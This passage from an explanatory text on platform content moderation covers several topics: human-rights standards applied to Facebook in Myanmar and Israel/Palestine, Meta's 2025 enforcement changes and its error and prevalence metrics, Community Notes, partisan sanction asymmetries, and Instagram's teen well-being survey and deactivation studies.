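- Necessity and proportionality: the limit is needed for that aim, works, and is the least intrusive measure that does.

A post might call Rohingya villagers animals and urge readers to drive them out. A published rule against incitement would satisfy legality, and protecting the villagers is a legitimate aim. The company must choose between removing the post, demoting it and turning off sharing. Demotion intrudes less than removal, but it may not be enough if the author has millions of followers. Demoting posts secretly under an unpublished rule would also raise a legality problem.

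The covenant also requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guide from 2012, lists six factors for assessing such speech: the context, the speaker, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and how likely it is to cause harm. An insult from a commander-in-chief during a military operation is therefore more serious than the same words from an unknown user in peacetime. The covenant's threshold is lower than direct incitement to genocide, so the 14–1 vote in The Hague is no reason to think Facebook should have left the army's posts alone.

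Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) applied human-rights standards to 232 Facebook posts. Facebook deleted half of the hateful posts during the monitoring. Most of the others stayed up even after the group reported them and appealed. The group chose posts it considered hateful, so its audit could find missed violations but not wrongful removals.

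BSR looked for both kinds of error in a later assessment, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, published in September 2022. Meta commissioned it after the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, recommended an independent review of Meta's moderation during the May 2021 fighting.

BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and that its software flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Meta missed more violations in Hebrew, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta also sent some Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A contractor's employee put the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, on a block list because a similar name appeared on a US list of terrorist organizations.

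BSR concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. It found several cases of unintentional bias, but no intentional bias. The comparison between languages measures fairness much as the one for job adverts does. The human-rights frame also covers the harm each error can do. A wrongful removal may silence a witness to a bombing, and a missed threat may put someone in danger, so a company can't excuse one kind of error by pointing to its success with the other.

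The two assessments also show how much a company's response depends on the question it asks. In Myanmar, the main concern was content that Facebook had left up, so an instruction to remove more would have been reasonable. On its own, the same instruction would have made things worse for many Palestinians in 2021.

### Can law written for states govern a feed?

Evelyn Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, warns against expecting too much of international human rights law. It developed to restrain governments, whose position differs from that of companies. For example, a knitting forum can ban political talk to stay on topic, but a government that bans it violates people's rights. US law also treats a platform's choices about what to display as its own expression, as the judges in the Rohingya case noted.

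The Guiding Principles address part of this because they were written with companies in mind and don't simply give them the duties of states. A platform's size also matters. Someone on a knitting site who wants to talk politics can go elsewhere, but that was much harder in Myanmar, where Facebook was the internet for most users. Local law would have been a poor guide there because the state was attacking the people who needed protection.

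A more difficult problem, which Douek also raises, is that the law is often too vague to decide hard cases. It gives even less guidance on ranking. The covenant does not determine whether a reply should count for five points or four, or whether the beach photograph should come before the columnist's remark. The test for limits also assumes a normal state of affairs that a company interferes with. A feed has no such state, because every item that moves up pushes another down, and even chronological order favours people who post often.

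I don't think this objection can be fully answered. The law can rule out some ways of running a feed, but it doesn't determine which of the rest is best. It can, however, direct attention to the system rather than to single posts. Amnesty asks for due diligence throughout the life of an algorithm, including after launch. In 2017 the relevant decisions were fairly broad, such as whether to employ enough staff who read Burmese, or whether to switch off automatic suggestions while the army was burning villages. Facebook could have made them without weighing six factors for every post. The later staff plan, described earlier, to remove a prediction of comments and shares in "at-risk" countries was a measure of this type.

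Such checks would also have to cover risks outside Myanmar. In October 2026 attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Malaysia, and police believe two viral Facebook clips triggered the attack, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026).

Another danger, according to Barrie Sander's *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (2020), is that companies may use the language of human rights to justify minor reforms while leaving their business model alone. The 2018 assessment gives some support to this concern, because Facebook paid for it and could quote it as approval of what the company was already doing, and because it did not test the ranking.

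The 2022 report is evidence to the contrary, because BSR found that Meta had harmed its users' rights even though Meta had paid for that report too. Meta said it would carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and it later built a Hebrew classifier. Critics can also hold a company to a standard it has publicly accepted.

That has not yet produced a remedy. Rohingya refugees asked Meta to fund a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh. According to Amnesty, the UN put the Rohingya's educational needs at $70.5 million for 2022, of which donors had provided 1.6%. Meta refused, saying that it does not directly engage in philanthropy. But the refugees had asked for the money as a remedy for harm that they said Meta had contributed to, not as charity. A company that follows the Guiding Principles should either provide a remedy or explain why it did not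 contribute to the harm.

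## Meta's 2025 change to content moderation: fewer errors, more harmful posts?

BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed many Arabic posts in May 2021 while missing violations in Hebrew. Better software or more reviewers can reduce both kinds of error. But a company that only changes how sure it must be before it removes a post will make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. In January 2025 Meta said it had been removing too much and would remove less. Whether the change succeeded depends largely on how people count the two kinds of error, which is what the integrity frame is mainly about.

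### From a written rule to an appeal

Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, divide integrity work into policy problems, such as what to forbid, and technical problems, such as how to find forbidden content. They also stress that the work is adversarial, because people who break the rules learn which techniques catch them and adjust.

The process starts with written rules, which Meta calls Community Standards. Classifiers, models trained on labelled examples, estimate the chance that a post breaks a rule. If the chance is very high, software can remove the post at once. If it is lower, the company can send the post to a human reviewer, demote it or wait for a user to report it. Authors may receive a strike against their accounts, and they can usually appeal. Meta restores posts it decides it removed by mistake, and the Oversight Board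 hears a small number of further appeals.

Some people break rules without meaning to. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a short course that lets people clear a first, less serious strike. Nearly half of those who answered a question about their violation said they hadn't known the rule.

### What a stricter threshold does

The software acts on a post when the estimated chance that it breaks a rule reaches the threshold. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break a rule. With a low threshold, the software might catch 90% of them and wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,000. With a high threshold, it might catch 50% and wrongly flag 0.05%.

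| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts caught | 900 | 500 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 8% | 50% |

Harmless posts are so much more common than violations that even with a 1% error rate, eleven in twelve flags are wrong. The strict threshold removes 95% of those mistakes but misses five times as many violations.

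Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 400 more violations but also flags about 9,490 more harmless posts, or roughly 24 for each extra violation caught. If every flag leads to deletion, the loose threshold is worthwhile only when a missed violation does more harm than 24 wrongful deletions. That may well be true of a credible death threat but probably isn't of a rude joke, so it makes sense to use different thresholds for different rules. The human-rights test of necessity and proportionality also supports this.

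Human review makes the choice between thresholds less stark. If reviewers checked every flag and never made mistakes, the loose threshold would produce 900 correct deletions and no wrong ones. But it would require nearly eleven times as many checks as the strict threshold, and reviewers do make mistakes. Demotion is cheaper and less drastic than deletion, but authors can't appeal a demotion they don't know about.

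### Prevalence and what it leaves out

Precision covers only the posts a company acts on. To estimate what it misses, Meta uses prevalence, the share of views that fall on rule-breaking content. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) called prevalence "the most important metric" and preferred it to the proactive rate, the share of posts Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported them. The proactive rate for hate speech was then over 97%. The preference was sensible, because a company that removes 97 hateful posts it found itself and three that users reported has a proactive rate of 97%, even if it misses another thousand.

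Meta's explanatory page *Prevalence* describes how staff sample views, label the content as violating or not, and publish the result as a 95% confidence interval. Measuring rare violations requires very large samples. If the true figure is 0.05%, a random sample of 100,000 views will contain about 50 violations, and chance alone could put the estimate between about 0.036% and 0.064%. For some rules, Meta therefore samples more heavily where violations are more likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar measure at Pinterest, which uses machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it.

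The measure has several gaps:

- It assumes that harm is proportional to views, so within a category the worst violation counts the same as the mildest.
- It is an average. As the Myanmar example showed, a tenfold rise in a small country can barely move the worldwide figure, and the same goes for a campaign against one person.
- It leaves out private messages and some other parts of the apps. Meta's definition of a view mentions posts, photos and videos, but not comments.
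- It counts only what the rules forbid. If a company drops a rule, posts that used to break it no longer count, and prevalence can fall while people see exactly the same feed.

Prevalence also ignores wrongful removals. A platform could bring it to zero by deleting everything, so it needs to be read together with a measure of errors. (Surveys that ask users what they have seen are a rival measure, and the next case turns on them.)

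### What changed in January 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in the announcement that the company had been "limiting legitimate political debate and censoring too much trivial content", as quoted in WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026). In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

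For most users, the largest change was to automated enforcement. Meta kept searching for illegal content and the most severe violations, but it would rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. It switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence threshold for others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. Kaplan also said that Meta would stop demoting most posts that its software had flagged only as possible violations.

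In the United States, Meta ended the fact-checking programme it had begun in December 2016. *Community Notes* (2025) explains that outside organizations assessed claims under that programme, and that when they judged a post false, altered or partly false, Facebook attached their findings and showed the post to fewer people. Meta replaced the programme with notes written by users, and does not show a post to fewer people because it has a note. It also loosened its rules on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender.

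The last change was to political content in the feed, which Meta had been reducing since 2021 because users had said they wanted less. Kaplan called that reduction blunt and promised a personalized approach based on signals such as likes and which posts people view. Political content need not break any rule, so this was more a ranking decision than an integrity one. The Twitter audit gives reason for concern, because its participants were less satisfied with the political tweets selected by engagement ranking than with those in the chronological feed.

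The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, welcomed part of the plan (EFF, 2025). It was encouraged that Meta recognized the mistakes of automated flagging, some of which had reportedly suppressed LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the lighter restrictions uniformly, not only to heated American political topics.

The Oversight Board was more critical of how Meta had made the decision. In April 2025 it said in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any human-rights due diligence beforehand. The Board asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis. In one of the Board's cases, about the British riots of summer 2024, Meta did not designate the UK a high-risk location until 6 August, after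 users had published all three of the inciting posts that the Board later ordered it to remove. Meta's errors in that case came before the 2025 change, but greater reliance on user reports could make similar ones more common.

### Meta's own figures

Meta has published five sets of results since the change. The clearest movement is in violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Errors | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
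|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals possibly wrong | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes cut in half | About 0.09% |
| April–June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher |
| July–September 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug that more than doubled wrongful removals | 0.15–0.16% |
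| January–June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% by the end |

The later rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Prevalence roughly triples in the last column, but the way Meta measured it changed during that period. The company attributes the July–September 2025 increase largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. It also announced that AI would help measure prevalence, starting with the following reports. It attributes the latest rise to "real world events", which is plausible for a category that can include footage of wars. The total also includes views that disturbing images received before Meta covered them with a warning rather than removing them.

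The first two increases are better evidence of a trade-off, because Meta attributed them at least partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. In early 2025 it also reported a small rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which it attributed to a spike in March. Most other categories stayed about the same.

The figures for errors need some care too. A company can cut the number of mistakes simply by removing less. Say it used to make 1,000 removals, 15% of them wrong, and now makes 500, 9% of them wrong. Its mistakes fall from 150 to 45, or by 70%. Halving the removals accounts for 75 of the 105 mistakes avoided, and greater accuracy accounts for only 30. These numbers are invented, but they are not far from Meta's. Its estimate for late 2024 implied a precision of 80–90%, and the latest figure is just over 90%, so the share of removals that are wrong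 has fallen much less dramatically than the number of mistakes in the United States. (The two estimates may not cover the same actions, so the comparison is rough.)

Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. That percentage would be tiny under almost any policy, because the total includes hundreds of billions of items, most of which nobody would consider removing. The one-in-ten figure is the relevant one for a person whose post was removed.

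Meta doesn't publish an estimate of the share of rule-breaking posts it catches, so an outsider can't work out where it has moved on the table of thresholds. Figures from the first half of 2026 are one sign that it can improve without a trade-off. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while overall precision held up. Meta credits the fall in prevalence to large language models that found violations its earlier systems had missed.

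### What outsiders counted

The largest independent count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to WIRED, its researchers collected nearly eight million comments on the Facebook posts of 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party, in the six months before and after the change. They used an AI system to find comments that probably broke Meta's current rules.

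| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

Because CCDH applied the current rules to both periods, the looser wording can't explain the rise. Classifier error probably can't explain all of it either. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the classifier was about 79% accurate in manual checks. If about a fifth of the flagged comments were harmless in both periods, the number of harmful comments still tripled. Error alone could explain the rise only if the error rate had changed a great deal between the periods.

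It is harder to tell how much of the rise Meta caused. The second period began with a new president and a new Congress, and people may have written more threats, or more comments overall. CCDH's study has no comparison group, such as politicians on a platform that kept its rules. *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* (Christopher, November 2026) reports another CCDH analysis, in which violent threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates rose fivefold on X before the midterm elections. That rise, on a different network and close to an election, suggests that politics can produce large swings without any change at Meta. Still, WIRED notes that Meta's proactive enforcement fell by about half in the months after the change, which probably affected how many abusive comments stayed up.

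Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not rise in 2025. Both claims can be true, because the roughly 53,000 additional abusive comments CCDH found are a lot for 100 politicians but too few to show up in a worldwide average of views. Meta's definition of a view also doesn't mention comments. Prevalence was not designed to detect a fourfold increase in the threats a representative receives, and a study of 100 politicians can't establish that the typical Facebook user now sees more hate.

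In an earlier study, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. It blamed the new policy for a rise in antisemitic abuse, but had only six days of comments from before the announcement for comparison. Meta called the method flawed and, according to JNS, said that the old rules would also have allowed all but one of the examples. If so, the examples are poor evidence against the 2025 change, but they do show that a comment calling a congressman a "moron Jew" can stay up even when a platform enforces its rules perfectly.

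### Notes that opponents agree on

The fact-checkers' replacement, Community Notes, began on Twitter. Users write notes to add context to a post, and other users rate them. Meta publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful. X's original formula predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates. The product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal after allowing for its leaning, and it has to be high enough.

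For example, ignoring $\mu$ and $i_u$, a note that favors one side might have $i_n=0.1$ and $f_n=0.8$. Users on that side ($f_u=1$) give it 0.9 and users on the other ($f_u=-1$) give it −0.7. A second note with no leaning ($f_n=0$) and $i_n=0.45$ gets 0.45 from everyone. If 80% of raters belong to the first side, the partisan note has the higher average, at 0.58, but the formula ranks the neutral note higher because its $i_n$ is 0.45 rather than 0.1.

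This protects a minority on the one line of division that the formula measures. In its March 2026 opinion on taking notes abroad, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board warned that many societies divide along several lines at once, such as religion, language and caste. In a place like Myanmar, rival factions of the majority might agree on a false note about the Rohingya. The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. In *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta promised to consider the Board's criteria. It also said it still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes.

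Notes do seem to reduce a post's spread once they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared posts on X with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of similar posts without notes that had spread in the same way until then, and found that posts spread less than their controls after receiving a note. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no sign that people whose posts were corrected posted misleading content less often afterwards.

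The greater weakness is that a harmful post may have done most of its spreading before a note appears, if one appears at all. The Oversight Board seriously doubts the programme because of publication delays and the small number of notes published. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a finding by the think tank Demos that notes on X were largely invisible to users during the 2024 British riots. Notes depend on agreement between people who usually disagree, which takes time and is hardest to get on the most divisive subjects.

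Notes also depend on the fact-checkers they replaced, because note writers often cite them. In a 2024 industry survey that *Community Notes* cites, 30% of fact-checking organizations expected to produce less after losing Meta's money, and 8% thought they might close. Meta has renewed fact-checkers' contracts outside the United States for 2026 with less funding, according to media reports that the Oversight Board mentions.

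### One rule and two parties

Meta also gave political bias as a reason for dropping the fact-checkers. American conservatives had complained for years that platforms punished them more often than liberals, and this was true on Twitter. *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 Twitter users who had posted a pro-Trump or pro-Biden election hashtag in October 2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended the pro-Trump users 4.4 times as often as the pro-Biden users.

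The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Since fact-checkers might be biased in deciding which sites are low quality, the researchers tried other judges, including a politically balanced group of ordinary people and a group of only Republicans, and the difference remained. A rule against sharing such sites would therefore have led to more suspensions of conservatives even if Twitter had ignored users' politics. This does not prove that Twitter did ignore them, because the researchers couldn't see why it suspended each account.

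Whether such a result is fair depends on what should be equal. Two hypothetical parties have 10,000 users each. In party A, 10% of users break a misinformation rule, and in party B 4% do. The platform applies the same classifier and the loose threshold from before to both parties, and suspends everyone it flags.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers suspended | 900 | 360 |
| Innocent users suspended | 90 | 96 |
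| Share of all users suspended | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Share of innocent users suspended | 1% | 1% |
| Share of suspensions that are wrong | 9% | 21% |

The platform meets the standard of equal treatment, since an innocent person runs the same 1% risk of suspension in either party, but it fails the standard of equal outcomes because it suspends members of party A at more than twice the rate of party B. Party B could also complain, because its members' suspensions are more than twice as likely to be mistakes. No adjustment can satisfy all three standards while the classifier is imperfect and the parties break the rule at different rates.

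To equalize the outcomes, the platform would have to spare 534 people in party A or suspend 534 more people in party B, even though at most 40 of those additional people had broken the rule. This is a strong argument for equal treatment in suspensions. The case for equal delivery was better with job adverts, because a woman who never sees a mechanic's vacancy has done nothing to lose the chance, while a suspension is supposed to be a response to something the person did.

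However, applying a rule equally is fair only if the rule itself is fair. A company chooses which falsehoods to police, and it could choose ones that are more common on one side. Suspensions also affect more than the people suspended, because a party that loses more accounts reaches fewer voters, whatever the reason. So although a large gap in suspensions doesn't prove bias, it is a good reason to make the company justify its rule and show that it treats similar posts alike.

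Community Notes offered another test, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans Are Flagged More Often than Democrats for Sharing Misinformation on X's Community Notes*, found that notes marked as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Republicans weren't noticeably overrepresented among X's users, so their numbers don't explain the gap. One-sided raters can't easily produce this result, although the users who write notes may still pick popular accounts or familiar opponents. If Facebook's users behave similarly, Meta's new system will also mark Republican posts more often. The penalty will be lighter, because a post with a note keeps its place in the feed.

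## Instagram and teenagers: counting rule violations and asking users

Meta judged its 2025 change mostly by counts of posts and views. In 2021, Meta's Instagram had asked a large random sample of its users what they had experienced on the app in the past week. About a quarter said they had seen someone discriminate against people because of their identity. Later that year, a Meta executive announced that hate speech made up only 0.05% of views on Facebook. The survey belongs to the well-being frame, in which users' bad experiences matter whether or not anyone broke a rule.

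### Three ways to measure how a life is going

Governments long used objective indicators such as employment, crime and economic prosperity as proxies for well-being. More recently, as Stray and colleagues describe, researchers have combined these with what people say about their own lives.

Some of these questions ask people to judge their life as a whole, which is known as life satisfaction. On a common scale from 1985, people rate five statements, such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. Other questions ask about emotions, such as how often in the past four weeks someone felt happy, depressed or anxious. The two kinds of question can give different results. For example, the parents of a newborn may be anxious, short of sleep and have less money than before, yet rate their lives more highly than ever.

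Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure well-being, and the choice affects their results, so a company could pick a measure that makes its product look good. Studies of social media have used self-esteem, civic engagement and satisfaction with the product. Stray and colleagues cite one study of over 2,000 students that linked social media use to greater life satisfaction and social trust. Another study they cite followed people over time and linked social media use to a drop in self-reported mental health of 5–8% of a standard deviation.

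In 2020 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 7010, for assessing how AI systems affect well-being. It recommends that developers choose indicators, collect data on them and use the results to improve the system. Stray and colleagues cite an introduction to it by Schiff and others (2020) as a sign that people are starting to apply well-being measures to AI. When indicators conflict, developers still have to decide which matter most.

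Another problem is that a recommender's ranking model learns from reactions that take seconds, while life satisfaction changes over months or years and for many reasons besides a feed. This is one reason Stray and colleagues list long-term well-being as a major open problem.

### What Instagram asked its users

Instagram's survey asked users about bad experiences on the app, a narrower subject than life satisfaction. Staff called it BEEF, after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework they based it on. It ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021, according to survey slides that became public as a court exhibit (Meta, 2024). CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts the number of respondents at almost 240,000.

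The survey covered 22 issues, and each person answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". Anyone who reported a problem got further questions about one such experience, including where on Instagram it happened, how often, and whether they knew the person responsible.

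| Age | Had at least one of the five issues in the past week |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | 54.1% |
| 16–17 | 57.3% |
| 18–21 | 55.7% |
| 35–44 | 43.5% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |
| Everyone | 51.6% |

CCDH goes too far in describing these as the shares of users who encountered at least one harm, because the 22 issues include the app crashing, too many adverts and a feeling that too few people see one's posts. Over a quarter of ordinary users had that last complaint in the past week. But nobody answered all 22 questions, so the share who had at least one of these experiences must be higher than the table shows.

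The answers about individual issues are more useful. Among users of all ages, 19.2% said they had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances, and 6.7% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said they had felt worse about themselves. Boys of that age were more likely than girls to say they had been bullied (14.4% versus 8.6%).

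Arturo Bejar, who ran Facebook's safety engineering until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, sent the findings to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021. The public learned of them two years later. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances within a week.

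The research team had first put that figure at 24.4%. Bejar's testimony also gives early figures for the same age group of 21.8% for being bullied and 39.4% for negative comparison. Neither matches the slides, which give lower rates for both boys and girls, so the slides are the safer source for both measures.

### A quarter of users and 0.05% of views

A rate per person over a week will be much higher than a rate per view, even if the two describe the same posts. If a share $p$ of all views fall on hateful posts, and these are spread at random, the chance that someone who views $n$ items meets at least one is:

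$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.05%, a person who views 580 items a week, or about 83 a day, has a 25% chance of seeing hate speech that week, almost exactly the 25.3% in the survey. So the gap doesn't by itself show that Meta's figure was false.

The survey also measured frequency, and those results match Meta's rate less closely. According to CCDH, people who had seen hate speech saw it three or four times in the week on average. If the random model were right, they would have seen it just over once. Reaching the reported number at Meta's rate would take about 1,800 views per user per week, or 250 a day. Meta's 0.05% rate is also for Facebook. If Instagram's rate was 0.02%, the average user would have needed more than 600 views a day, which seems too many. Some of what people reported was therefore probably in comments, which Meta's definition of a view does not explicitly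 include, or was content that they considered discriminatory but Meta did not.

For other harms, arithmetic can't close the gap, because prevalence doesn't cover them.

| Experience | Users reporting it in the past week, Instagram, 2021 | Meta's rate of rule-breaking views |
|---|---|---|
| Saw discrimination | 25.3% | 0.05% for hate speech (Facebook, 2021) |
| Was bullied, age 13–15 | 14.4% of boys, 8.6% of girls | 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment (Facebook, early 2025) |
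| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9%; 13% at age 13–15 | Prevalence leaves out private messages |
| Felt worse about themselves | 19.2% | Usually no violation to count |

Among people who received unwanted advances, 68.6% said they received them in direct messages. Even in public, a hurtful comment may be within the rules. The journalist Barbara Ortutay quotes Bejar's account of someone replying "Get back to the kitchen" to his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. Bejar called this "far from being policy violating" and didn't think more content review would help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) adds that even vulgar sexual messages to children didn't necessarily break Instagram's rules.

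Bejar testified that before 2015, well over 90% of the problems people reported to Facebook didn't violate its policies. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. An insult may depend on a private joke or on who sent it, so a moderator who sees only the words can't recognize it.

People also rarely report what upsets them. In the email to executives, Bejar wrote that 51% of users had a bad experience each week, that 1% of those reported the content and that 2% of those got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it and one would get the content taken down. The 5,100 seem to include people whose app crashed, so the reporting rate for serious problems may be higher. The figures are still a reason to worry about Meta's later decision to rely more on user reports for lesser violations.

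### Meta's objections and Bejar's proposals

Meta spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that the survey covered users worldwide and didn't define unwanted advances precisely. The worldwide coverage matters when estimating a figure for American teenagers, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with prevalence, which is normally a worldwide average too.

The second is more serious. One person might count a clumsy compliment as a sexual advance, and another only an explicit demand. A company that plans to punish the sender needs a definition that both sides can know in advance. But a survey of well-being can reasonably let the recipient decide what was unwanted, and a precise definition would exclude some of the experiences the survey was meant to find.

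The survey method has other weaknesses. People may remember something from three weeks ago as having happened last week. Instagram asked for age at the end of the survey, so it has ages for only the 67.5% of respondents who finished. The team's revision nearly halved the figure for unwanted advances, so all these rates are best treated as approximate. Still, only a very large error would make a weekly rate of 13% among young teenagers a small problem.

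Bejar's remedies differ from an integrity team's. He wants teenagers to be able to mark a message or comment as unwanted and give a reason in their own terms, such as "it's gross", without having to show that it broke a rule. Facebook had tried something similar. Of the 13- and 14-year-olds who started its reporting form for "bullying and harassment", 11% finished it. After staff rewrote the form with teenagers and added help suited to each problem, 82% finished it, although it had more steps.

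He also wants companies to publish, every quarter, the percentage of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances, so that outsiders could see whether it was falling. Meta's August 2026 settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general gives an independent auditor access to the company's raw data. But Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute, quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), expects the audit reports to stay confidential.

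### How much of this could a recommender change?

Most unwanted advances arrive by message, so a better ranking formula would do little about them. Strangers send 93.8% of them, and a system that suggests accounts to follow might help those strangers find teenagers, but the survey didn't cover that. Ranking is more relevant to negative comparison. Of the people who had felt worse about themselves, 40.9% said it happened in Feed or Stories and 36.3% in Search or Explore. Nearly two-thirds didn't know the person who had posted.

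To address this, Instagram staff had already worked on a cap on how much content from beauty and fashion influencers a user sees. The cap would work through re-ranking, like X's limits on repeated posts by one author. It would also show less of this content to people who enjoy fashion and feel fine afterwards.

The survey can't show that Instagram made anyone's life worse, because people who already feel bad about themselves may compare themselves with others more, on the app and elsewhere. But it included a small experiment, in which a holdout group of respondents had not received the changes that Instagram's community teams made in the first half of 2021. Compared with that group, ordinary users were less likely to have seen violent images that bothered them and had less trouble posting, but had more concerns about privacy. The changes apparently made little difference to most of the issues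 tested. Meta's slides mention no other significant differences, although the company had planned the sample to detect a gap of one percentage point.

### What happens when people leave

Researchers outside the companies can rarely change a ranking formula, so they have mostly tested the effects of social media by paying people to stop using it. In 2020 Hunt Allcott and three colleagues published the largest such experiment up to then. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks spent more time with others offline, and an index of their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

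A much larger trial followed in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid about a quarter of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

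Afterwards participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.041 in the Instagram group. The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer passes the study's significance test after correction for the many outcomes the researchers examined.

These effects are small, equal on average to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Instagram had roughly 15% of that effect. But the average doesn't show who benefited, because the same figure would result if about 2% of people moved up two steps on the scale and nobody else changed.

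Some groups may have benefited more than others. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while every other group's estimate was less than half as large. This fits the higher rate of negative comparison among girls in Instagram's own survey. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the evidence that the groups differ is borderline (p = 0.062), so another trial is needed to confirm the difference.

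The trial also compared Instagram with other apps more than with life offline. People who left Instagram saved about 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other things on their phones. If TikTok and YouTube harm people in the same way as Instagram, the trial would miss most of that harm. Participants also quit individually, whereas a teenager whose whole class quit might gain more, because nobody would be missing out, or lose more, if the class had no other way to keep in touch.

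Nobody under 18 took part, so these results don't settle the argument about younger teenagers. Stray and colleagues describe the evidence on adolescents as mixed. Much of the wider research consists of correlations, which may be unreliable. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions compared with the experiment. A correlation between screen time and depression among 14-year-olds could therefore overstate or understate the effect of social media.

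| Study | What changed | Result | Does it isolate the recommender? |
|---|---|---|---|
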